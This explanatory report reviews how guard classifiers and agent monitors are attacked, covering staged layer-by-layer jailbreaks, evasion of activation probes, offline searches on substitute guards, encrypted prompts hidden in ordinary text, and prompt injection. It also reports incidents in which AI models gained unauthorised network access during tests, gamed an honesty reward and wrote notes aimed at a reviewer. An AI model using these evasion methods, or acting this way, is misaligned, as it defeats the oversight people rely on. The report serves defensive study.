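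- The budget, in units that readers can compare, and whether it paid for one question or many. Hayase and colleagues needed 2,000 requests to find a suffix that got 99% of new texts past OpenAI's moderation filter. Each request carried up to 32 texts, so the program could have tested as many as 64,000.
- Whether the attack adapted, and to which part of the system. OpenAI's 0% after repairs refers to a jailbreak that it had found before making them, so it does not measure how the repaired system would hold up against a new search.
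- The false positive rate at the same threshold, preferably on ordinary traffic. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that the monitors caught 94.8% of a set of difficult biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases, but gives no false positive rate beside them.
- How the tester scored success, and which attempts the rate includes. In Franco's study, the combined success rate of tree search and persuasion against Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one judge's vote was enough and 1.4% if all five had to agree. Opus 4.8 looked weaker than Fable 5.1 by the first rule and stronger by the second.
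- The whole curve, starting with unaltered inputs. OpenAI's moderation filter had let 34% of Hayase and colleagues' texts through before the attack began. After 320 queries with five added tokens, 84% got past it and 59% got past Llama Guard, which made Llama Guard look much the stronger of the two. With more queries the gap narrowed, and both rates approached 100%.

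## Which defences raise the attacker's cost

The number of tries an attacker needs depends on how likely each one is to succeed and how much the attacker learns from each failure. A developer can reduce both, and can also restrict how many tries an attacker gets or limit the damage when one succeeds.

### Layers

AI companies often put several checks in a row, so that an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose three guards each let through 1 attack in 100 and make their mistakes independently. An attacker who learns only that a request failed needs, on average,

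1 / (0.01 · 0.01 · 0.01) = 1,000,000 tries

An attacker who can tell which guard blocked the request can deal with the guards one at a time. About 100 tries produce something that gets past the first guard. The attacker keeps it, spends another 100 tries on the second guard and 100 on the third:

1/0.01 + 1/0.01 + 1/0.01 = 300 tries

This assumes that the pieces still work when the attacker combines them.

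The figure of a million tries also assumes that the guards fail independently. If any attack that beats the first guard has a 50% chance of beating each of the other two, a blind attacker needs only about 400 tries. Guards trained on similar data may well share weaknesses. In Hackett and colleagues' study, one kind of character change got every prompt past every detector, so running all of those detectors in a row would not have stopped it.

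McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tried a staged attack on a real layered defence. They protected the open model Qwen3-14B with an input guard and an output guard. Each guard was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model given written instructions and a few examples, and this simple setup outperformed every downloadable guard in the comparison. The strongest ready-made attack, which reworded each request persuasively up to 40 times, never got past the guards on a set of unambiguously harmful requests.

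The staged attack developed a separate jailbreak for each part of the system and then combined them. When the attacker could see which part had blocked an attempt, the best of four combinations succeeded on 71% of the same requests. The researchers had set the guards to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could accept, so a usable version of the defence would probably stop fewer attacks. However, the jailbreaks interfered with each other when combined. Against the model without guards, the combined attack worked less often than persuasive rewording alone, so layered defences are somewhat harder to break than adding up the difficulty of breaking each part would suggest.

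McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to hide which layer blocked a request. At the time, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 showed this, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. A developer can make all refusals look alike, for instance by having the main model write them. Response times can also reveal the layer, because a request blocked at the first check gets a faster response. Sending every request through all the layers removes that clue but wastes some computation. Uniform refusals also make it harder for honest users to understand why the system refused their requests.

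### Reading the model's internal activity

A layer of defence adds the most protection when it fails on different attacks from the other layers. Activation probes and similar detectors could do this because they read the main model's internal activity instead of its text. Two sets of results from 2026 suggest that they do fail on different attacks, but that an attacker can still beat them.

JBShield is a detector that looks for two signals inside a model, one associated with harmful subjects and one with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its developers had reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, even for a gradient attack modified to disturb the two signals. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a more effective attack that weakened the harmful-subject signal and the model's tendency to refuse at the same time. The attack left the jailbreak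 signal fully active but could still evade JBShield, which needed both signals. An attacker has to beat both layers of a two-layer defence, but can evade a detector that requires two signals by suppressing either one.

The attack succeeded on 47 of 88 requests (53.4%) in the main tests. This rate excludes the other 12 of the original 100 requests, for which the search never produced a candidate. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so the weakness was not limited to one calibration setting.

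They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It takes 15 measurements, at three depths in the model and at each of the last five tokens, of how far the model's activity points in a direction linked to refusal. RTV compares this pattern with the patterns for ordinary harmless prompts and for openly harmful ones:

score = min( *d*₊, *d*₋ )

Here *d*₊ is the distance from the typical harmless pattern and *d*₋ the distance from the typical harmful one, both scaled by how much the measurements normally vary. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both patterns. It lets an openly harmful request through, assuming the model will refuse it.

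RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design and succeeded on 7 of 100 requests, using 13 times as many search steps. Their explanation resembles the one for LADE, the detector that reads the main model's own probabilities. The attacker has to push the internal activity away from its normal harmless pattern to get a harmful answer, but has to restore that pattern to avoid detection.

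The result is promising but narrow. RTV's threshold allowed it to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, and when that share was lowered to 1%, it caught only 81% of the earlier attack's prompts. The average search against RTV used 514 of its 600 permitted steps, so the limit cut many searches short and longer searches might succeed more often. Derya and Sunar tested a single small model and attacked their own defence. RTV also did worse than JBShield on three of nine standard attacks. In one of these, a language model rewords the request into natural prose. RTV caught only 58% of that attack's prompts, while JBShield caught 77%.

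Google's probes for Gemini have a similar weakness. Kramár and colleagues trained them to recognise requests for help with hacking and compared them with Gemini models that read the text. In one test they applied publicly known jailbreaks to harmful requests, and in another they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request as part of a story.

| Check | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten requests missed | Ordinary coding requests flagged |
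|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

The probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than either language model, but it missed more of the rewritten requests. The researchers call the rewritten set adaptive, although the final version rewrote each request only once, without feedback. They first tried revising each prompt after seeing whether it worked, but this did no better. They write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

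Google deployed the probes anyway because the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, so an operator can afford to apply it to all traffic. The probe also misses different attacks than a language model does, so adding it to a language model improves detection more than adding a second language model of the same kind would. Anthropic combined a probe with a text classifier in its newest Constitutional Classifiers for much the same reason.

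### Retraining on new attacks

A developer who can't prevent every bypass can try to make each one short-lived. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a guard can learn from a single example. They gave the defender one successful prompt from each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers retrained Llama Guard 2 on them, adjusting its threshold so that it refused harmless requests about as often as before.

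The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts using the same strategies. It fell by a factor of more than 15 on variants the guard had not seen, such as a different code or an added disguise. Most of the gain came from the imitations. Without them, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded against the retrained guard across both kinds of test, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

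The researchers chose the unseen variants in advance, so nobody studied the retrained guard to find what it still missed. Kanwat's retrained guard shows how much this can matter, because it resisted prepared attacks but not an adaptive search. Peng and colleagues themselves warn that attackers who know how a developer retrains may design attacks around that method.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the guard of the Chinese security company Sangfor since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training examples, check them, keep mainly those that the current guard classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and retrain the guard on them. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. In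 two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

The paper follows six of the threats in the order Sangfor repaired them. It measures the guard by its F1 score, out of 100, which combines the share of harmful inputs the guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Threat | Before any repair | After repairs for earlier threats | After its own repair |
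|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | – | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Dangerous false advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Repairs for earlier threats helped a little with later ones, but the guard became reliable against a threat only after training on it. After five rounds of repairs, two of them for disguised requests, it still scored 68.7 on requests written in mathematical symbols. Fast retraining therefore works well only against tricks that attackers have already used.

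The 16 to 24 hours also start only once staff have confirmed the threat. If 15 repairs ran one after another at that speed, the guard would have had a known hole for a sixth to a quarter of the two months, not counting the time each threat went unnoticed. Some of the authors work for Sangfor, and the test sets come from its customers' traffic, but the repaired guard also did well on prompts from three published attacks that the team had not trained it on.

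Whether this delay is acceptable depends on how many exchanges an attacker needs to do harm. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer can block the jailbreak before the attacker finishes. When one answer can do serious damage, a fix the next day comes too late. The developer may also never learn of a jailbreak that an attacker keeps private and uses sparingly.

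### Watching accounts instead of single requests

UK AISI's automated search used about 660,000 queries. A system that judges each request separately would not link the queries from a search like this, so the institute recommends batch-level monitoring, such as a ban for repeated flags.

Repeated flags can be strong evidence even when a single flag is weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user sends 1,000 harmless requests a month and the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of them, an average of one a month. If false flags occur at random, the chance of ten or more in a month is about one in nine million, so a company could close accounts at the tenth flag in a month and almost never ban an ordinary user. An attacker whose search produced 330,000 flags, and who abandoned each account after nine, would need almost 37,000 accounts.

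People who test computer security or study viruses for a living will collect many more false flags than average, so the company has to make exceptions for them or review their accounts by hand. An attacker can pretend to be one of them.

Attackers can also use other people's accounts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that, according to the technology company Cisco, some attackers appeared to be using compromised business accounts instead of paying for their own. A large business sends so many requests that a few hundred extra flags might not stand out. The AI company can compare the text of requests across accounts, because an attacker's successive attempts often differ only slightly. The institute's experiment, on accounts exempt from bans, doesn't measure how well these defences would work against an attack spread over thousands of accounts.

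An attacker with a copy of the guard, or a close enough substitute, can avoid most of the monitoring by doing the search offline. McKenzie and colleagues developed their attack on a substitute system with a different underlying model and simpler instructions, then used it on the real one. It succeeded on 33% of the harmful requests, using at most 40 queries to the target per request, which are much harder to notice than several hundred thousand.

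The 33% came from an attack that used more access than a complete outsider would have. To save time, the researchers chose the most promising jailbreaks by checking them against the target's separate parts. They expect this version of the attack to fail against an output guard that reads the answer as the main model writes it. Transfer helped attackers much less in the tests by Hackett and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues.

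Developers can make it less useful for attackers to practise on a substitute for the guard. McKenzie and colleagues recommend keeping the guard and closely related models private, and training the guard on data that nobody else has. Following this advice means giving up the benefits of publishing a guard, which lets others inspect and use it. If a company deploys a downloadable guard unchanged, any attacker can get an exact copy and practise on it without limit.

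Banning accounts does little against prompt injection, however many queries the attack takes, because the person who planted the text usually has no account with the AI company. Any flags are recorded against the account of the victim whose assistant read the text.

### Limiting what a bypass can do

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not depend on recognising planted instructions. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one language model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a second reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

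If an assistant had to read a supplier's web page and draft a reply to the supplier's message, the planning model would fix those steps before the system opened the page. If the page contained an instruction to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger, the plan would have no step for that. Even if the user had asked the assistant to send something, a rule could forbid sending private mail to an address taken from a web page.

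*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, the simulated office that Nasr and colleagues used. They left designs of this kind out of their study, so it has no adaptive result for CaMeL to compare with those for the filters. To beat CaMeL, an attacker has to find an action that the plan and the rules already allow, because better wording alone is not enough.

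CaMeL makes an agent less flexible. The same publication describes its performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but this depends on the tasks. A user who says "do whatever my manager's email asks" wants the agent to take instructions from the email, which the planning model can't read. The system must then refuse, ask the user to approve each step, or relax the separation that protects it. Somebody also has to write the rules, which will block some legitimate work if they are strict and leave gaps for attackers if they are loose.

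*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes injections that give the agent a different task from those that give it false information while it does its assigned task. If the supplier's page contains a false price, the assistant may put it in the draft without breaking any rule. CaMeL can restrict where the price goes, but it cannot detect that the price is wrong.

The design does not protect against jailbreaks, because the planning model trusts the user. A guard meant to block dangerous subjects still has to judge the request itself.

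### Whether a perfect filter is possible

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, no filter can stop every attack. The failures described so far were of particular guards, so they left open whether a better one could.

Their main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects and has no access to the model's internals. For any source of varied, harmless prompts, they show how to construct a model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from the harmless ones. The harmful prompts take about as little effort to produce as the harmless ones.

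The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set amount of time for anyone without a secret shortcut. A standard example is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who doesn't know the primes is believed to have no quicker method than squaring *r*, taking the remainder, and repeating this *t* times. More computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the last. Whoever chose the primes can first reduce the huge exponent 2^*t* to a much smaller one. If *n* has about 2,000 binary digits, a few thousand multiplications then suffice, even when *t* is a billion.

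The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the faster filter does not.

A block of encrypted text would look suspicious, so the attacker also has to disguise it. Language models normally choose each word partly at random. In the proof, harmless prompts come from a language model, and the attacker runs that model with the encrypted data in place of the random choices. The result reads like any other harmless prompt. The constructed model reverses the process to recover the data, then solves the puzzle and obeys the hidden request.

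A second theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. It applies only where harm is very hard to recognise, as it might be in a long business plan with a damaging consequence buried in it. A filter can still detect answers that are obviously harmful. Ball and colleagues also show that filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them can fail in a similar way.

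The theorems prove that such models can exist, but not that today's models behave this way. No company sets out to train a model to solve hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks before. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016.

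The assumption that the filter is much weaker than the model is more realistic. Kramár and colleagues note that using a comparably capable model to monitor every exchange could double the cost of the service, so companies use smaller filters. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need safeguards, and that an operator who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model. Ordinary jailbreaks already exploit the gap in capability more crudely, with codes or odd spellings that the main model can decode but the filter cannot.

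The theorems assume that the filter has no access to the model's internal activity, so they don't apply to a guard that reads it. This gives developers a reason to work on such guards, although the attack on JBShield shows that they can still be defeated. The theorems also don't apply to CaMeL's rules, which restrict the agent's actions and don't need to identify the harmful prompt. Account monitoring would not help against the constructed attack, because the filter cannot distinguish its prompts from harmless ones, so they would produce no unusual flags.

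### What real attackers have been doing

A guard with known holes can still be worth running if most attackers never look for them. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of records that criminals and other hackers had left while using AI tools. Most of the time, people simply said they had permission, and the model complied. They claimed to own the equipment they were attacking, or called the work a hacking competition or a search for bugs. Some split a task across several sessions, and one group's platform used neutral words for hostile actions. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

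None of these attackers needed gradients, hundreds of thousands of queries or a private copy of a classifier, so a guard that fails only against such methods would have been a real obstacle to them. This is one argument for imperfect guards. But according to Cisco Talos, the guardrails in use gave little protection on every platform it saw, so the attackers may have kept to simple methods because those worked.

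One bulk mailer, for example, asked a model about sending messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. When the mailer answered that they were former users of his website, the model withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for the names of the data files, which pointed to other companies.

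The system needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof that the user controls the target network. A company's own security tester could truthfully make the same claim of permission as an attacker, so a better text classifier would not solve this problem, and lowering the threshold would also block honest users.

The attackers in these records are probably more careless than most. Axios reports that Cisco's researchers found the records because the attackers had exposed them online by mistake, and people who protect their records may also be better at hiding their requests. The analysis also does not separate a main model's refusals from a guard model's decisions, so it is weak evidence of how any particular guard performed.

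Using AI, novices built tools that technically worked but that they couldn't improve or repair, while experts built highly effective ones. A guard that only experts can beat would therefore stop many people, but not those who could do the most damage with the model's help.

Attackers can also switch to an unguarded model. Cisco Talos watched one attacker give up on a model that refused and finish the job with an uncensored version. For tasks that an unguarded model can do equally well, making a guard harder to beat soon stops adding protection, because switching models is easier than beating the guard. A stronger guard is worthwhile where the protected model can do something dangerous that freely available models cannot.

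## What the evidence means for AI systems that watch other AI systems

Most of the guards described so far failed against attackers who could keep trying, by hand or with a program, until something worked. A monitor of an AI agent uses the same kind of technology, but it also has to catch the agent itself, which may get only a few chances to evade it and learn nothing from them. Operators therefore can't use bypass rates from guard tests to predict how often a monitor will fail, although guards and monitors are likely to share some weaknesses.

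### Monitors in use in 2026

UK AISI's primer defines monitorability as how well overseers can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it works as intended. A monitor's alarm can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier agent (an agent built on a leading model) to watch another. By contrast, three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked were small classifiers.

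An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. It separates monitoring after an agent has acted from measures that can block an action. These measures include classifiers, code reviews, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered checks: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red-teamers attack it and audits current traffic.

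Anthropic had to extend its monitoring in the summer of 2026. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

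Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents. It asked outside testers to run their own monitors over each model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to give those monitors a description of what the exercise permits.

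### Activity that no monitor reads

A monitor's miss rate applies only to the activity it reads. If the monitor covers a share *c* of an operator's agents and misses a share *m* of the harmful acts it reads, and harm is equally likely everywhere, the total share missed is

1 − *c* · (1 − *m*)

If a monitor reads 90% of harmful acts (a hypothetical figure) and misses 0.2% of those, it still misses about 10% of all harmful acts. Making it better at detecting harm in what it reads would barely reduce that share.

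Such gaps in coverage are common. ai.rud.is notes that, according to the August report, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Guard models have had similar gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from May 2025 to April 2026, in which nobody had to defeat a classifier because the filters were not running.

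Anthropic's investigation of the July incidents had a gap too. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but the AI agent it used to find these transcripts missed a set. Anthropic found that set in August while preparing material for the evaluation organisation METR, and discovered in it a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

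### What carries over from guards

Like a guard, a monitor is a model trained to judge text, and the agent it watches writes much of that text. An agent's record contains its reasoning, its messages, the commands it ran and the output of its tools. Kanwat found that several guards could confuse the text they had to judge with other text in the same prompt. A monitor built on a language model also receives a record and a question about it, so it could make the same mistake. However, Kanwat tested only guards, and a larger model might distinguish the record from the question more reliably.

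The evidence on guards applies most directly when the adversary is a person outside the company. A user who wants an agent to break into someone's network can make as many attempts as one who wants a chatbot to explain how to do it. Anvil, Anthropic's automated attacker, got guarded models to carry out nearly all of its hacking tasks. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may reach the monitor as well as the agent, because a monitor that reads tool results also reads the planted text.

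A monitor has evidence that a prompt-injection detector lacks. An instruction to forward a mailbox may look like routine office work on the page where it appears, but a monitor can see that the user asked only for a draft reply. This evidence helps only if the monitor uses it well. MELON also examined the agent's tool calls and still failed, but it only checked whether the same call appeared in two runs. A capable model that checks whether a call serves the user's request might be harder to beat.

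Ball and colleagues' proof about fast prompt filters also has less force here, because a frontier agent may check another agent's work at length.

Developers test monitors, like guards, mainly on prepared examples. Guard developers can collect jailbreaks that people have used, but before an agent is in use there are no real cases of it causing harm, so monitor developers have to make up records of an agent behaving badly. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

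### What a watched agent lacks

Adaptive attacks on guards worked because each failed attempt gave the attacker information. A monitored agent may never see the monitor's verdict, remember nothing from earlier tasks, and have to stop at the first alarm. Under those conditions, it can't run a search like AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers, so its chance of evading the monitor is roughly the monitor's miss rate on the agent's first attempt.

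This advantage depends on how the operator responds to an alarm. When a monitor blocks an action, the agent can tell that the action failed, which reveals the monitor's decision. If the operator then lets the agent continue, the agent can use that feedback to try again. Anthropic's new classifier avoids this by ending the task.

Training is different because it gives a model a very large number of tries. If the model's reward depended on avoiding alarms, training would reinforce any behaviour that avoided them, harmful or not. Anthropic therefore modified the version of its classifier that runs in training environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. The company also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. It tries to prevent this because it is concerned that such training teaches a model to hide its actual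 reasoning.

An agent can also do harm without trying to evade its monitor. Anthropic's preliminary explanation of the July incidents is that the models recklessly pursued a narrow goal and may have interpreted signs of a real network in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. In such cases, a monitor's miss rate on realistic mistakes is more informative than its resistance to an adaptive attack.

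### The arithmetic of several harmful acts

An attacker who wants one working exploit needs to get past a guard once. An agent that needs several harmful acts to do serious damage has to get every one of them past the monitor. If the monitor misses each act independently with probability *m*, the chance that it misses all *n* is

*m*^*n*

At the 23% miss rate in AISI's tests, a monitor would miss five acts in a row about 0.06% of the time. Each further act by a monitored AI system makes detection more likely, whereas repeated tries help a person attacking a guard model.

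Independence is a strong assumption, however, because the same monitor, with the same instructions, judges five acts by the same agent in pursuit of the same aim. If it misunderstands the purpose of the first act, it will probably misunderstand the rest. In the extreme case, it gives all five acts the same verdict, and all five pass 23% of the time.

The middle column below shows a less extreme case with invented numbers. In a fifth of tasks, the monitor understands the work poorly and misses 95% of harmful acts. It misses 5% in the rest, so the average miss rate is still 23%.

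| Harmful acts needed | All pass, independent misses | All pass, some tasks much harder to judge | All pass, same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 5% | 18% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 15% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.00004% | 12% | 23% |

A test that presents harmful acts one at a time gives the first row but can't distinguish the three columns. To do that, the tester has to run the monitor on whole sequences. The result could also be better than the independent column, because a monitor that rereads the full record may recognise from the fourth act what the first three were for.

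The damage also depends on when the alarm comes. Suppose again that misses are independent and the agent attempts five acts. If the first alarm stops the agent before the flagged act takes effect, an average of 0.3 acts take effect. If the monitor doesn't read the record until the next day, all five do, although it will almost certainly flag at least one. A late alarm may be enough when the company can restore deleted files from a backup, but the company can't undo the theft of data. In its August report, Anthropic makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from its internal use of models.

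Stopping an agent at the first alarm also has a price. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and each of them can set off a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per action and 500 harmless actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

An operator who wanted to interrupt no more than 1% of such tasks would need a false positive rate of about 0.002% per action, fifty times lower. That would require a higher threshold, which would let more harmful actions through. A second, slower model could review each alarm while the agent waits, but this would add delay and use more computing power.

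People who receive many false alarms may also stop believing the true ones. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. The reviewers were checking training material rather than a working agent, but an operator who relies on people to confirm alarms runs the same risk.

### AI judges that score the tests

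Researchers must decide whether harm occurred in each test attempt. There are usually too many attempts for people to read, so a language model judges them instead. This judge reads text written by the system under test and can make the same kinds of mistake as a guard or a monitor.

The effect of such mistakes depends on how common success really is. If *r* is the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

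measured rate = *s* · *r* + *f* · (1 − *r*)

If *s* is 76.4%, the share that FAR.AI's automatic grader recognised, and *f* is 1%, the judge would make a weak safeguard look better than it is and a strong one look much worse. It would report an attack success rate of about 39% when the true rate is 50%, and about 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. In the second case, more than nine in ten of the recorded successes would be mistakes.

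Those figures hold only if nobody exploits the judge. A search program that keeps whatever gets the highest grade will also keep attempts that the judge grades too generously. People also exploit generous grading, as some participants in Anthropic's first bug bounty did.

Training against an automatic reward can have the same result. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. A higher honesty score during that training would have been poor evidence that the model had become more honest. The model had also begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

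Errors that a judge shares with a monitor are harder to notice. Suppose an agent commits 100 harmful acts and the monitor misses 20. A judge then labels the acts to establish what the monitor should have caught, and overlooks 15. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the monitor's, it overlooks about 3 of the 20 missed acts and 12 of the 80 caught ones, so the measured miss rate is 17 out of 85, or 20%, which is correct. If the monitor also missed all 15, the measured rate is 5 out of 85, or about 6%, which is less than a third of the true rate. Shared errors are more likely when a developer builds the monitor and the judge from the same model.

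The same concern applies to Anthropic's search of 9.2 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the conduct of Claude models. The search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what those looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident would be a harder test. In the August *Risk Report*, Claude also reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. That review may well catch errors, but it doesn't replace an outside reviewer.

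People can check a judge by reading a sample of the transcripts it passed, but a sample gives only a loose upper limit on the rate of rare events. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 9,200 undetected cases in a set of 9.2 million. Adding known harmful examples to the set and counting how many the judge finds is more efficient, but it measures performance only on kinds of harm that someone has already thought of.

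### Whether the risk is low today

Anthropic argues that misalignment, where a model's goals or behaviour conflict with what its developers intended, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rated this risk "low" in August 2026, up from "very low" in February.

The August report's argument has eight main claims, and several would hold even if monitoring failed completely. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. Others are that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic knows about is low, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed.

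Monitoring matters most for the claims that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Anthropic considers prevention "likely" if it knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is unknown and pervades the model. Anthropic is therefore least confident in its safeguards where it would need them most, so it relies more heavily on such misalignment being rare.

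This structure makes the argument less vulnerable to the evidence about guards. If a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, the ability to cause harm and a failure by the monitor, its probability is roughly the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, each conditional on the ones before it. Raising the monitor's miss rate from 0.2% to 23% multiplies the probability of catastrophe by 115, but it may still be small if the model almost certainly lacks the ability to cause harm.

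In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also give low risk as their best guess, but with much less confidence in the safeguards. They attribute the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubt that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

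Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement still only modestly supports Anthropic's safeguards, because their main reason for agreeing weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its argument, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might already have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

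In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded that existing oversight techniques largely work well for current systems but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken. It drew on 25 interviews with experts, who disagreed about whether watching and restricting a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

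AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings. AISI also relies on monitors itself. After agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people, it paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

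These positions are compatible. A monitor that misses 23% of harmful acts is still well worth having if the alternative is to catch none. But a developer who wants to deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe needs far better evidence to argue that the monitor will prevent one.

### What a safety argument would have to show

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six claims for independent evaluators to test from inside an AI company. Three of them concern coverage, capability and trust: monitors run wherever the company uses agents internally, they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and they are themselves trustworthy. The proposal deals only with detection and leaves out measures that block an agent or contain the damage.

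Coverage is the easiest of these to establish, because a company can count its agents' actions and check how many of them a monitor read. The count has to include test environments, contractors and outside partners, where Anthropic's gaps occurred.

Capability is much harder. According to AISI, showing that invented attacks resemble the harm an agent would do in real use is a difficult and unsolved problem. A developer can partly avoid it by giving testers more than the agent would have, such as the monitor's verdicts, thousands of tries and a description of its design. If the monitor still catches nearly every attack, the developer doesn't need to predict exactly how an agent would behave. Guards' past results under such conditions suggest that many monitors would fail. The developer would then have to rely on the agent having fewer tries and less feedback than the testers, and show that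 those limits hold in practice, including during training.

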